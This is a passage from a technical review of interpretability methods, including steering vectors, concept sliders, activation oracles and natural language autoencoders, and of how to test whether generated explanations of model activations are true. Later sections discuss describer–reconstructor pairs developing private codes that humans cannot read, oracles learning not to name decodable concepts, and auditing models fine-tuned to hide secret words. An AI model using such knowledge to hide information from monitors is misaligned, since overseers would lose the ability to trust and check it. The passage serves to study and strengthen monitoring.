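The numbers 16 and 256 refer to examples per concept. On object names, the trained probe read better than Decoder-as-a-Probe and beat the model's own answers (82.3%), but it steered much worse. More examples lowered its steering success from 9.7% to 5.0%. As in the invented taxi example, the probe seems to rely on features that separate the objects well but that the language model hardly uses to name them. The trained probe also read names better and steered them worse in four other vision-language models, although the steering gap was small in InternVL3.5-8B (13.8% against 17.2%).

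The edit might only push the model toward an English word. To test this, De Senneville and colleagues reworded the question and then used a question in Chinese. Colour steering worked almost equally well in Chinese (83.0%), which suggests that the edit changes the colour the model perceives. For object names, success fell from 43.8% to 11.7%. The effect on names may be tied more closely to the English word, but names may also be harder to steer in Chinese, since success with directions built from class averages also fell, from 28.0% to 10.8%.

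The method can also steer toward colours outside the four in the estimate, for which the trained probe has no direction. This succeeded 25.2% of the time. In one picture, removing "blurry" from a moving taxi made the model answer that the car had stopped. Changing four attributes at once was less reliable. De Senneville and colleagues say that the answers then depended on the question's wording, and that they selected the example they show.

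For specificity, they set every method to a success rate of 40% and asked about things that should not have changed:

| Method | Unrelated attribute flips, yes-or-no attributes | Object name changes, yes-or-no attributes | Unrelated attribute flips, attribute types | Object name changes, attribute types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class averages | 6.3% | 19.7% | 9.5% | 23.1% |
| Trained probe | 6.2% | 16.8% | 5.9% | 10.9% |
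| Decoder-as-a-Probe | 2.6% | 4.7% | 4.3% | 8.7% |

The advantage is clear for the yes-or-no attributes, which are 570 separate properties with 16 positive and 16 negative examples each. For the four attribute types, the trained probe had 256 examples per concept, and its side effects were only slightly worse.

De Senneville and colleagues also measured how often each linear method gave the same answer as the model, right or wrong. On colour, Decoder-as-a-Probe agreed with the model 73.8% of the time and the trained probe 54.5%. The measure favours Decoder-as-a-Probe because that method approximates the model's answers, while the probe learns the labels. A probe trained on the model's answers would be a fairer comparison. Despite this advantage, Decoder-as-a-Probe agreed with the model less often than the label-trained probe on object names (75.0% against 81.5%).

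The method also uses labels to choose pictures that show a rare attribute, though its formula is label-free. When pictures were drawn at random instead, accuracy on the 570 yes-or-no attributes fell from 73.7% to 66.7%, though it barely changed for colour, material, shape and activity taken together.

Open questions are slow because they need a backward pass for each of the model's 2,560 dimensions. This takes 185 seconds per picture on a Tesla V100, an older graphics processor, so 64 pictures take more than three hours. A question with two possible answers takes 0.37 seconds per picture. Open questions also work only for concepts that are a single token. The method can't distinguish "riding horse" from "riding bike" because it uses only "riding". Steering toward "maroon", which the model splits into several tokens, never succeeded.

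Linear methods also seem unable to recover some properties in this test. The model recognised laughing correctly 95.1% of the time, while the best linear reading scored 65.9%. Averaging all of a person's tokens may dilute the few that cover the face.

### Sliders for image generators

In image generators, researchers often steer with trained low-rank updates. An early example, from Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, turns a contrast between phrases into an adjustable control. For an age slider, the neutral prompt c might be "person", with "old" as c₊ and "young" as c₋. The frozen model supplies the training target:

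ε* = ε(x, c) + η Σ_p [ ε(x, (c₊, p)) − ε(x, (c₋, p)) ]

Here ε is the predicted noise, x is the partly denoised picture, and η is the strength of the contrast. Each p is an attribute to preserve, such as race, and appears in both phrases of a pair so that it cancels out. Training adjusts B and A until the adapted model predicts ε* from the neutral prompt alone. The adapted weights are W + αBA, so the user can change α without retraining, and a negative α reverses the effect.

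They tested the sliders on Stable Diffusion XL, mostly turning them on only after the first few denoising steps to keep the layout. They measured success by how much the edit increased CLIP's score for the match between the picture and a description of the edit, and side effects by LPIPS, a learned measure of distance from the original picture. For age, the slider scored 3.93 on success and 0.06 on distance, compared with 1.10 and 0.15 for Prompt-to-Prompt, an editing method that manipulates attention. For rust, success was about equal (7.60 against 7.67), but the slider changed the picture much less (0.09 against 0.25).

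The preserved attributes and the low-rank constraint both made age edits less likely to also change a person's race or gender. The rate of these unintended changes was 0.10 with the full method, 0.36 without the preserved attributes, and 0.19 without the low-rank constraint.

These sliders need someone to name the attribute first. Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, let the attributes come from the pictures. They generate about 5,000 pictures from one prompt, convert them into CLIP vectors, and compute the principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most. They then train one low-rank update for each component vᵢ with the loss

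Lᵢ = 1 − cos( φ(xᵢ) − φ(x), vᵢ )

where φ is CLIP's image encoder, x is an estimate of the finished picture without the slider, and xᵢ is the same with it. The loss is 0 when the slider moves the picture exactly along its component.

People judged sets of pictures made with three random sliders more diverse than the base model's in 72.4% of comparisons. A test of artistic styles compared pictures with a reference set made using the names of 4,388 artists. Pictures from 64 automatic sliders matched this set better than those from 64 Concept Sliders, and 10 automatic sliders were enough to equal the Concept Sliders.

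SliderSpace's components describe pictures as CLIP encodes them, and the method never examines the diffusion model's activations. The study's suggestion that such directions point to structured internal representations in diffusion models therefore goes beyond its evidence. Replacing CLIP with FaceNet, a face-recognition model, produces finer controls for faces. The sliders show what the generator can vary, but which variations the method finds depends partly on the encoder.

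Later work has made the controls easier to build or more specialised. *FreeSliders* (2025) requires no training and extends sliders to audio and video. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) trains a small update on very little data, and the sign of α determines whether the update turns the lights in a scene on or off.

### Is it the model's own direction?

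*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a successful steering direction as a control handle. Such a direction may mix several concepts, and other directions may work equally well. If the later layers compute r·h from the representation h, adding αv to h changes the result by α(r·v), so every direction with the same r·v has the same effect. With r = (1, 0), the directions (1, 0) and (1, 7) steer the answer identically, although (1, 7) mostly changes the second entry of h, which doesn't affect that answer. A specificity test detects this only if it includes a question whose answer depends on the second entry.

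Using differences that occur naturally is a better check. Given activations for a red and a green taxi, one copies only the difference along the unit vector v:

h_green ← h_green + v( v·(h_red − h_green) )

If the answer changes to "red", moving the representation along v by a natural amount is enough to change it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly distinguishes activation patching, which tests whether information is sufficient for a behaviour, from amnesic probing, which tests the effect of removing it. A direction that passes both tests is a much better candidate for one the model normally relies on.

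De Senneville and colleagues made a series of pictures whose colour changed gradually from yellow to red. The visual tokens moved in a straight line when projected onto the plane of the yellow and red directions, so natural changes of colour do move the tokens in this plane. The projection doesn't show how much of the change happens outside the plane.

The copying test can still mislead. Suppose red taxis have the activation (1, 0) and green ones (−1, 0), but the model's answer depends only on the second entry, which is always 0 for taxis. If v is (1, 1)/√2, the formula changes the green taxi's activation to (0, 1), and the answer changes even though the model never used either entry to tell the colours apart. Copying the red taxi's whole activation would reveal the problem, because the second entry would stay at 0 and the answer wouldn't change.

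### Has the edit left the normal range?

In that example, the edit works by producing a value that never occurs naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that several common interventions, including simple shifts along an average difference, push activations away from their natural distribution, even when they produce the intended behaviour. The earth mover's distance, which measures how far one set of points must be moved to match another, was larger between edited and natural activations than between two natural sets.

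The steering tests of Decoder-as-a-Probe make large edits. At α = 1, the added vector is as long as the mean of the object's visual tokens. If a token of that length were at right angles to the added vector, the edited token would have a cosine similarity of 0.71 to the original. Single tokens are usually longer than their mean, so the real change is probably smaller, but a high success rate at this strength is still weak evidence of what happens within the normal range. The same concern applies to sliders. *CASL* (2026) trains Concept Sliders with a scaling factor of 1, then runs them at strengths of up to 128 for comparison.

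Researchers can report the size of an edit alongside the natural variation in activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this for the text model Gemma 3. Its edited activations kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals, which it describes as well within the natural range. But the middle 90% of natural pairs lay between 0.997 and 1.000, so a similarity of 0.991 would fall outside that range. Its other control is more convincing evidence that the effect did not come from a general disturbance. Edits at other token positions moved the activations about as far, but only edits at one particular position had the effect.

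### Has the adapter added a new route?

A slider, like the update trained through the diffusion oracle, may not use the model's own mechanism. An age slider might strengthen what the model already does for the prompt "old person", or it might add wrinkles through a path the frozen model never uses.

Slider studies test only the pictures, which isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. For example, one slider reduced the share of pictures with distorted hands from 62% to 22%. Concept Sliders attributes this to an ability already latent in the model. The slider's training target comes entirely from the frozen model's own predictions, which supports that view, but the target doesn't determine how the update reaches it.

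Comparing activations before and after training is a first step. Khayatan and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA to emphasise places, colours or sentiments in its captions. They took the activations for a word such as "bus" and grouped them into 20 clusters, using each cluster's average uₖ as a concept. The logit lens supplied words for each one. Some concepts stayed recognisable and gained a few place words, while others changed completely. They then measured how far fine-tuning had moved the images in a cluster:

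Δₖ = average of (bₘ − aₘ) over the images m in cluster k

where aₘ and bₘ are the activations of image m before and after fine-tuning. For most of the words tested, the shifted concepts uₖ + Δₖ shared more words with the fine-tuned model's concepts than the original ones did. Khayatan and colleagues take this as evidence that simple shifts can recover what fine-tuning learned.

Part of this result follows from the arithmetic. Since uₖ is the average of aₘ over the cluster, uₖ + Δₖ is the average of bₘ, the fine-tuned activations of the same images. The comparison therefore mainly shows whether fine-tuning kept the images in similar groups. Recovery was also better when the images in a cluster had moved in similar directions (a correlation of 0.65 for the colour training), which is more informative. In those cases, one constant vector can imitate much of the fine-tuning, but it could still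 point in a direction the original model never used.

A stricter test would first swap natural activations to find the components the frozen model uses to make people look old. It would then hold those components at their values for a young person while applying the slider. If the slider depends on the model's own mechanism, it should stop working. If the people in the pictures still aged, the slider would be using a different mechanism.

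## Testing whether generated explanations are true

A false written description can read as smoothly as a true one, so it is harder to notice than a failed edit, which visibly leaves the picture or the answer unchanged.

Some descriptions are false because the explainer hallucinates, filling gaps with its own expectations. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* gives the example of a sentence about the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards, which Carl Reiner hosted on 9 March 2002. An explainer that reads only "awards ceremony" from the activation might supply the wrong host or date. It might also write only that an awards ceremony took place, which is true but too vague to be useful.

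Text recovery is a different problem, because the answer is right but reveals little about the model. Suppose a language model reads "I walked out after twenty minutes", and an oracle is used to determine from the activations whether the model has classified this as a bad review. The oracle can reconstruct the sentence, classify it independently, and answer yes, even if the model never classified the review at all.

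An explainer can recover other inputs too. If it reads "umbrellas" from a vision-language model's activations, it can infer a wet street that the model may not represent. If it recovers the words "get out of my house" from a model's activations on speech, it can infer that the speaker is angry without any information about their voice.

The studies below tested models only on text, although some of the models, such as Gemma 3, also accept images. We found no image or audio versions of these tests except some controls for diffusion models, though others may exist.

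### Invented and vague answers

Bauer and colleagues built AObench, a set of eleven tests for activation oracles. Some check whether the oracle invents details or gets the whole subject wrong, for example by confusing a problem about ice cubes with one about hen houses. Another checks whether its answers are specific enough that they could be wrong.

They also changed the training questions to discourage text recovery. A language model split a chain of reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question was meant to be unanswerable from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from its activations. Replacing the older training questions with these raised the overall chance-adjusted score from 0.244 to 0.310. With all their changes it reached 0.435, and the score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205.

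The two goals conflict to some extent. A test that counts only false statements would favour an oracle that says almost nothing. The new questions at first made hallucinations more frequent, which Bauer and colleagues attribute to the oracle making more specific claims. Setting that effect aside, they report that the score for avoiding hallucinations rose from 68.8% to 84.6%.

The oracle's score also depends on how many activations it receives. When it had to explain why a model was about to revise its reasoning, it scored 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with the last fifty. It needed about twenty to match the same language model answering from the text, so a test with one activation would have made it look useless.

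In one AObench task, the oracle receives activations from identical words that follow different earlier text. For example, "she walked to the bank" might follow a paragraph about fishing or one about loans. If the oracle's answers don't change, it is probably reading only the words themselves. But passing the test doesn't rule out text recovery, because the oracle could also recover the earlier paragraph from traces in the activations.

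A text-only baseline addresses this more directly. Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the same task using the text instead of the activations, and it did about as well as the oracle. They consider this weak evidence because they ran the experiment only once, early in the project. They also note that the text-only model is a copy of the model under study, so it can compute the same activations itself. Equal scores would mean that the oracle is no better than reading the text for monitoring a model, but the oracle could still show which activation contains the information.

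### When to believe an oracle

A planted fact makes both problems easier to detect. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) extends Karvonen and colleagues' test, in which models hint at a secret word. The prompt might be "Hint me", so an oracle can't identify the word just by recovering the prompt's text.

The experiment used 20 secret words, 100 prompts and three wordings of the question, which gives 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. Without activations, the oracle would receive the same input for all 20 words, so it could be right at most 5% of the time on average. This limit follows from the design, and the experiment did not include a run without activations to check it.

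Their main question was whether an oracle's confidence tells us when to believe it. Confidence is well calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. They sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and computed

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) |acc_b − conf_b|

where n_b of the N answers fall in bin b, acc_b is their accuracy and conf_b their average confidence. If every answer came with 90% confidence and half were right, the error would be 0.4. An oracle could get a low error by always stating its average accuracy, which wouldn't help to pick out the right answers. They therefore also report the AUC, the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

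The table gives the range over four oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters.

| Source of the confidence | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer word | 21.7–43.3 | 0.037–0.255 | 0.666–0.905 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 21.9–42.9 | 0.057–0.177 | 0.724–0.887 |
| A number the oracle writes | 21.7–43.3 | 0.562–0.783 | 0.404–0.531 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 21.7–43.3 | 0.069–0.425 | 0.635–0.813 |
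| Scoring the 20 possible words | 53.3–64.6 | 0.078–0.131 | 0.922–0.959 |

The confidence score that an oracle writes is useless. One oracle wrote "100" for practically every answer. Scoring each possible answer word works best, but it requires a list that contains the right one. Without a list, agreement among repeated samples was the most reliable measure. Bauer and colleagues found something similar on their own version of the task. Their oracle was right 46.6% of the time overall and 94.3% of the time when at least eight of ten samples agreed, but only 19.4% of cases had that much agreement.

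In almost all its wrong free-text answers, the oracle named none of the twenty words and wrote things like "secret" or "password" instead. When Torrielli and colleagues made it choose from the list in those same cases, it picked the right word a third to a half of the time. A wrong description therefore doesn't show that the information is missing, or even that the oracle can't extract it.

A fine-tuned oracle can also learn not to name a concept that remains decodable, as Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) show in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*.

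These confidence measures need only the oracle's output probabilities or repeated answers, so one could apply them to the diffusion oracle without changing it. However, they might not be calibrated there. For example, if an oracle has learned that taxis are yellow, all twenty sampled answers may be "yellow" even when the taxi is green.

### Rebuilding an activation from words

The natural language autoencoders mentioned earlier can test an explanation without a known answer. One model (the describer) puts an activation h into words, and another (the reconstructor) turns the words back into a vector ĥ. If ĥ is close to h, the text must contain much of the information in h.

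*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes the original design by Fraser-Taliente and others. The describer is a copy of the model under study and receives the activation h in place of a word's embedding. The reconstructor is another copy, cut off after the layer that h came from. It reads the description, and a trained matrix and bias convert its last activation into ĥ, the reconstruction of h.

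Both models first train on Claude's summaries of the text before each activation, then train together to reduce the reconstruction error. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the describer needs reinforcement learning because it affects the error only through the words it samples. A penalty keeps the describer's style close to what it was after the first stage, because reducing the error doesn't require readable English.

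In the version that Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, describe, both vectors are first scaled to length √d, where d is the number of entries. The rebuilding error is then

‖h − ĥ‖² / d = 2(1 − cos(h, ĥ))

which is 0 for a perfect match and 2 for vectors at right angles. Results usually appear as the fraction of variance explained, the same measure as R², so returning the average activation every time scores 0. According to Šekrst and Geld, the autoencoders for three Claude models reached about 0.6 to 0.8.

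### Does a good reconstruction make the description true?

Šekrst and Geld argue that an activation can be reconstructed accurately from a description that is partly false. In their example, a description says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The mention of "sorry" may be enough to reconstruct the activation, so the claim about softening bad news could be false without increasing the error. This is an idealised case, since changing that claim would normally change the reconstruction a little.

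A small movement is enough to make the problem serious. Suppose the activation for a yellow taxi is (10, 1), where the first entry encodes a taxi in a street and the second its colour. "A green taxi in a street" gives (10, −1), and the error is

2(1 − 99/101) ≈ 0.04

A description of something unrelated, at right angles to the activation, has an error of 2. Getting the colour wrong adds only 2% as much error as getting the scene wrong. Training still favours the true colour, but weakly, and the describer can get most of its reward without naming the colour correctly.

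*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tested this on one released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. It used the reconstructor R as the judge of a candidate description c:

score(c) = cos(R(c), h)

For each of 40 conversations, the first test compared the correct description with eight from other conversations, and the correct one won all 320 comparisons. The second test compared the correct description with versions that differed by one false claim, such as "copyright" instead of "trademark". The correct description won 60.2% of these comparisons, which is compatible with the 50% expected by chance, given 35 conversations and a standard error of 6.7 points.

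The test assumes that the original description is true. If the describer had made up "trademark", replacing it with "copyright" would swap one error for another, and even a perfect judge could only guess. But a perfect judge would score as low as 60% only if about 80% of the altered claims had been false originally, so hallucinations probably explain only part of the low score. The judge could also compare each description with the activation itself, an advantage no human reader has.

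Fraser-Taliente and others removed single claims from descriptions and measured how much the error grew. Šekrst and Geld report that the error grew more when the removed claim was true than when it was false, and that among false claims, it grew more for those related to the text. Both effects were noisy. The results fit the taxi example, in which being close to the right subject earns most of the reward. The share of invented details also stayed about the same during training.

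The two models might also develop a private code. "Yellow" could come to mean a taxi seen from the front, which the reconstructor could decode but a person couldn't. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) looks for such codes in an audit of 1,517 single claims. It flips each claim, measures how much worse the reconstruction becomes, and separately judges whether the claim is true. If a false claim helps the original reconstructor but not an independent one, it is probably part of a code. *On the Monitorability* found little sign of a private code in its autoencoder. Having another model reword the descriptions without changing their meaning harmed the reconstruction only 2.1% as much as using a description of another activation.

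Descriptions can also lower the reconstruction error by quoting the input text, and this can account for much of a good score. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* trained a describer that received activations from twelve consecutive positions. On average, its descriptions contained a run of 11.2 tokens copied exactly from the source text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. A reconstructor that received the last twelve tokens of the text instead of a description explained 64% of the variance, compared with about 80% for the full system.

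### Hidden words and fine-tuning objectives

The descriptions can still be informative. Blasi Núñez and colleagues added and subtracted activations to test whether the descriptions changed accordingly. For example, Chicago is to Illinois as Houston is to Texas, so the activation for Illinois minus Chicago plus Houston should lead to "Texas". At the best position, 80–87% of descriptions named the right word, and they almost never named the subtracted one. They succeeded 77–82% of the time even on analogies where the activation for the third word alone (here Houston) never led to the answer, so the describer responds to more than the general subject.

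They then had the describer read the difference between a fine-tuned model and the original:

Δ = h_fine-tuned − h_original

The prompts were neutral and never mentioned the secret words. The descriptions still identified most of them, although the describer had not been trained on such differences. The most informative positions often came before the user's prompt, where the text contains no clue.

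They also counted how often the descriptions for one model named another model's secret. The describer mentioned "book" for every model, and "song" to a lesser extent. Its success on the model that was hiding "book" is therefore much weaker evidence than its success on a word it rarely mentions.

Broader objectives were harder to recover. Three models had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports. An AI agent had to work out what had changed, and its answers received grades from 1 to 5:

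| What the agent could use | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Activation differences read with several older methods | 3.55 |
| Activation oracle | 3.18 |
| Natural language autoencoder | 2.67 |
| Questions to the models, without activations | 1.80 |

The autoencoder helped, but less than the other methods that read activations. Its descriptions usually opened with a label such as "blog-style article" and mentioned the important subject only in passing, so the agent tended to follow the label.

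*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tested descriptions on information that writers reveal without stating it: a blogger's age, the period of a book, and the native language of somebody writing in English. Qwen3-8B inferred this information more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text, for almost all of 32 ways of asking. The descriptions clearly made useful information accessible, but it is less clear that Qwen had already inferred the answer, because the model that wrote the descriptions had extra training and may have made the inference itself. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so the text contained clues that a stronger model could use.

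### Proposed improvements

One remedy is to reward true claims. *Evaluating and Improving* did this by using a language model to check each description against the text before the activation and several possible continuations. Penalising false claims throughout training made the descriptions vague. Applying the reward only in the final 50 training steps, after 500 without it, made the claims considerably more accurate and only slightly vaguer. The reward covers claims about the text but ignores claims about what the model intends, which the checker cannot verify.

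Training longer on reconstruction error alone isn't a reliable solution. After the first 100 training steps, the reconstructions kept improving, but descriptions of how the model solved mathematics problems and descriptions that revealed a book's period both became less useful.

*On the Monitorability* suggests adding a term that compares true descriptions with close rivals. Such a term could be

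L = max(0, γ − s(c) + s(c′))

where s is the score, c is a true description and c′ a false one. The loss is zero only when the true description leads by at least the margin γ. In the taxi example, this would make the colour matter as much as it needs to. But somebody has to supply pairs whose truth is known.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* instead uses a decoder that tries to reconstruct the source text, so a reader can inspect the reconstruction before trusting any answer based on it. With training that rewarded recovery of the main point, details, names and numbers, the method beat its best rival by up to 17.1 points on the main point and up to 9.3 on details. The same model supplied those rewards and graded the results, which may have favoured the method. In the version with the largest gain on the main point, 36.6% of the outputs were highly repetitive. Even a perfect reconstruction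 would only show what text the model was given and would not show how the model interpreted it.

### From text to pictures and sound

These tests don't, in principle, require text input. Each needs something such as a known fact or a way to change the activation, and images and audio can often provide it. The table shows why no single test is enough.

| Test | False explanation it would catch | False explanation it would let through |
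|---|---|---|
| Planted fact | The wrong secret word | The right word with a false account of how the model uses it |
| Shuffled activations | A colour guessed from the question | "Yellow" inferred from the presence of a taxi |
| Text-only baseline | A judgment credited to the model that the explainer made from the input | An invented detail in an explainer that beats the baseline on average |
| Rebuilding error | A kitchen instead of a street | A yellow taxi instead of a green one |
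| Predicting an intervention | A supposed cause that makes no difference when changed | A supposed cause that always changes together with the real one |

A proposed image version of the planted-fact test would use twenty copies of a vision-language model. All would see the same invented taxi logo, but each would learn a different name for the firm and hint at it without stating it. An oracle that recovered the picture would find the logo but not the name, so the 5% limit would still apply. An image generator can't give hints in words, but each copy could learn to draw a different colour of taxi for the same made-up word in the prompt. For sound, a short melody could replace the logo. The planted-fact test is probably the easiest to transfer, because the researcher decides the right answer.

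The diffusion oracle has already been tested with shuffled activations. A proposed stricter version would swap activations only between pictures of taxis. If the oracle reads colour from the activations, its accuracy should fall sharply whenever the swapped taxis differ in colour, but if it infers "yellow" from the presence of a taxi, its accuracy will hardly fall. The test with identical words in different contexts could also be adapted to images by pasting the same taxi into two scenes and having the oracle describe only the taxi's patches.

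Giving the explainer the original input is the equivalent of a text-only baseline. Yamamoto and colleagues did this for diffusion, but a stricter version, in which the baseline gets the same training as the oracle, has only been proposed. In a vision-language model, the picture and the question determine every activation, so a strong enough baseline could match the oracle on everything. Audio allows a more useful comparison because a transcript leaves out the tone of voice. If an oracle detects anger in cheerful words and a transcript-only model can't, the oracle must have used more than the words.

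The rebuilding test is the hardest to transfer, and its image version is also a proposal. Words can't easily express the exact texture of a patch or the slant of a surface, so an activation rebuilt from a true description may be inaccurate. A description could also score well while leaving out what is specific to a token, because all visual tokens share a component. For the earlier invented token 10m + c, the description "part of a picture" could be enough to rebuild 10m, with an error of only 0.01, without mentioning the taxi. To prevent this, researchers would have to subtract the average activation before training.

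Pictures have one advantage here, because an edit establishes which description is true. For example, one can recolour a taxi from yellow to green, change nothing else, and check whether the reconstructor places "a green taxi" closer to the new activation than "a yellow taxi". Unlike the test in *On the Monitorability*, this one doesn't have to rely on the describer's own text. Such pairs could also supply the true and false descriptions for the proposed training term. A probe would still have to confirm that the activation contains the colour.

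Predicting the result of an intervention comes closest to testing an explanation of what a model does. Šekrst and Geld describe an example in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers thought the model first represented "Texas". They replaced that representation with one for California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, as their explanation predicted.

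Suppose that, according to a generated description, a model recognises taxis in pictures by their roof signs. A proposed test would remove the sign without changing the taxi's colour and check whether the model still outputs "taxi". It would then restore the sign and change the colour. If researchers always changed both together, the description could pass the test even if the model relied on colour.

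A description could fail this test and still be true of the activation. *Evaluating and Improving* tested whether descriptions revealed that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. After the first 100 steps, neither longer training nor better autoencoders improved the result much. It also cites a later study by Karvonen and others, in which several methods that read activations were no better than the transcript alone at predicting the effect of changes to a prompt. An activation may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different input. For example, a describer could correctly report that the activation encodes a taxi and a roof sign, but have no basis for saying what the model would do without the sign.
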